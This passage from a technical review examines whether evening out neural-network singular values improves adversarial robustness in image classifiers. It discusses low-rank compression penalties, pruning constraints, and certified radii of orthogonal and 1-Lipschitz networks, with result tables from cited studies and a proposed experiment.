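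They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on aerial photographs of different types of land use. They used a version of FGSM and two five-step attacks, Jitter and Mixup. Jitter adds random noise to the model's outputs before calculating the loss, and Mixup combines the gradients from several darkened copies of the image. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network and data | Attack and size | Ordinary | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
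|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, aerial | FGSM, 0.3 | 54.96 | 43.39 | 53.30 |
| VGG16, aerial | Jitter, 0.045 | 85.05 | 67.41 | 79.81 |
| VGG16, aerial | Mixup, 0.75 | 23.05 | 20.13 | 47.31 |
| Vision transformer, aerial | FGSM, 0.3 | 89.71 | 62.45 | 69.94 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.3 | 34.97 | 28.74 | 32.77 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Mixup, 0.75 | 16.12 | 38.98 | 81.26 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.3 | 32.09 | 30.32 | 38.05 |

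The penalty made the low-rank networks more robust in every row, but under FGSM and Jitter it usually recovered only part of the robustness lost to compression. The comparison also favours the penalty, because Schotthöfer and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best against each attack.

The large gains under Mixup are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the penalized VGG16 was still 81.26% accurate under five steps of Mixup at size 0.75, but one step of FGSM at size 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 32.77%. Mixup must therefore have missed damaging perturbations within its larger budget.

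Schotthöfer and colleagues also applied the penalty to an uncompressed VGG16, so the results don't reflect the effect of dropping directions. Under FGSM at size 0.3, accuracy was 54.96% without the penalty. It fell to 48.89% with a moderate penalty strength of 0.01 and rose to 68.01% with a strength of 0.1. They don't report the singular values for this test, so it is unclear whether the gain at 0.1 came from the top or the bottom of the spectrum.

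### The largest values change too

All of these methods can reduce the largest singular values, so better robustness doesn't show that raising the smallest ones helped. In RobustDLRT, the penalty acts much more strongly at the top. The rate at which it changes with a singular value σᵢ is

2σᵢ(σᵢ² − α²)/R

For diag(10, 1, 0.001), the penalty's derivative is 16.3 for the largest singular value and −0.0008 for the smallest. A gradient step therefore lowers the largest value almost 20,000 times as fast as it raises the smallest. If a singular value is exactly zero, the penalty doesn't change it.

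Schotthöfer and colleagues give the singular values for one layer of VGG16. Compression without the penalty raised the largest by 49%, from 1.86 to 2.78, and lowered the smallest one kept by 13%, from 0.94 to 0.82. Neither version has a near-null direction among the values listed, so the layer's conditioning worsened mostly because amplification increased. Singh and colleagues report only condition numbers, so it's unclear which end of the spectrum their penalty changed.

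The confusion is even clearer in work on pruning, which removes individual weights to make a network smaller. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that heavy pruning makes networks fragile by making their weight matrices ill-conditioned. Its "condition number constraint" adds log(‖W‖² + 0.0001) to the loss for each layer, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. This penalizes the size of the weights rather than the condition number of the matrix. Dividing the example layer by 10 cuts the penalty from 4.62 to 0.01 but leaves the condition number at 10,000. Raising the layer's smallest singular value from 0.001 to 1 reduces the condition number to 10 but slightly increases the penalty.

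Feng and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a strong combination of white-box and black-box attacks, which could change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by up to 8/255. With 90% of the network's weights removed, the constraint raised accuracy under attack from 49.9% to 54.1%. With 95% removed, it raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%. They also measured lower condition numbers during training, but smaller weights could explain the gain in robustness just as well.

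Better conditioning can also give an attack more useful gradients, which would make a regularized network look less robust compared with an ill-conditioned one. This could partly explain the low scores of the orthogonal networks in Savostianova and colleagues' tests. Those tests used only a one-step attack, so we can't tell whether the orthogonal networks were really less robust or the attack was just less effective on the ordinary network.

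### Orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz networks

Some networks come with a mathematical guarantee, which avoids the problem of weak attacks. A network is 1-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this property gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

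The difference between the two scores is called the margin, and L is a limit on how much the network can stretch any change in the image. With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 1, the radius is 1.41.

A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer's largest singular value is at most 1 and its activation functions are 1-Lipschitz. Dividing the example layer by its spectral norm gives diag(1, 0.1, 0.0001), which meets the condition on singular values but still has a near-null direction. An orthogonal layer's singular values all equal 1, so it preserves the length of every vector.

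Preserving length allows larger margins. Suppose two images from different classes are 2 apart along the third direction. The layer diag(1, 0.1, 0.0001) leaves them 0.0002 apart, and the later layers cannot enlarge the difference, so at least one image has a certified radius of at most 0.0001. An orthogonal layer keeps the images 2 apart, so both can have a radius of 1.

The network can be just as hard to fool despite the smaller certificate. If the network classifies only by the sign of the third entry, its boundary can still lie halfway between the two images, and an attacker still needs a perturbation of length 1. Brau and colleagues explain that, with two classes, the certificate equals the distance to the boundary if the gradient of the score difference has length 1. If the gradient is shorter, the certificate is too low. Orthogonal layers therefore help partly by making the certificate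 more accurate.

Orthogonality doesn't produce large margins on its own. *Lipschitz Thinking* recommends a loss that penalizes any margin too small for the desired radius. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a network with orthogonal layers, trained to favour accuracy over margins, reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly with a sufficiently large certified radius, was 0%.

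*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compared several designs on CIFAR-10, all trained with extra computer-generated images. The radii below are Euclidean lengths for the whole perturbation, not limits on each pixel.

| Design | How it controls the singular values | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | Orthogonal | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
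| Lip-reg | Penalizes amplification | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| SLL | Limits amplification | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt did best, but it has 512 million parameters, while the others have 68 to 83 million. Among the smaller networks, those that control only amplification did about as well as the orthogonal ones. But Hu and colleagues report that SLL and similar layers, which control only amplification, become nearly orthogonal during training even though nothing forces them to. Training for large margins apparently raises their small singular values, so the comparison can't separate the effect of raising small values from the effect of limiting large ones.

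On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 22.4% for a radius of 1. The perturbation in the panda example has a length of about 2.7, so even the larger radius doesn't cover it.

A network can also have a perfectly even spectrum and remain vulnerable to attacks that change every pixel. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orthogonal network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 36/255. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, a perturbation that can be about 12 times as long as the certified radius. Feng and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with 90% of its weights removed and no constraint on their size, was still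 49.9% accurate at the same pixel limit. The designs and attacks differ, but the gap suggests that training against the relevant perturbations matters more than an even spectrum.

These results provide little evidence about vision-language models. Standard attention is not Lipschitz, because the weights it uses to average tokens depend on those tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

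### Raising only the smallest values

To isolate the effect of near-null directions, researchers would have to raise the smallest singular values while keeping the largest fixed. They could adapt CondLR's clipping step to raise only the values below a tenth of the layer's largest, bringing them up to that level. The example layer would become diag(10, 1, 1). They could compare this network with two controls, one with the same largest values but no lower limit and one with its smallest values set to zero.

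Holding each layer's largest singular value constant isn't quite enough. In the earlier example of diag(10, 1, 0.001) feeding into diag(0.001, 1, 10), raising both small values to 1 changes the combined matrix from diag(0.01, 1, 0.01) to diag(10, 1, 10). The network can now enlarge a perturbation tenfold, although neither layer's largest value has changed. Researchers would therefore also have to match the largest singular value of the whole network's Jacobian at the test images. The lower limit on the singular values also couldn't remove the exact null directions of a layer with more inputs than outputs.

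Researchers would then need to test the networks against strong adaptive attacks, including long runs with many random restarts, black-box searches, perturbations transferred between the networks, and attacks like GRILL and SSGRA that work around weak gradients. If the network with raised values withstood all of them better, near-null directions would be at least part of the cause. If it did worse against ordinary attacks but equally well against the strongest ones, the small values had mainly been hiding vulnerability from the ordinary attacks. A gain could still come from recovering useful features, so researchers would also have to check whether successful attacks on the control network push representations into its bottom subspaces.

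None of the studies discussed here evened out a network's singular values and then tested it against adversarial attacks, though others may have. In *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024) introduced a penalty that directly targets the condition number. It lowered the condition number in networks trained on handwritten digits, but they tested those networks against noise, not adversarial attacks.
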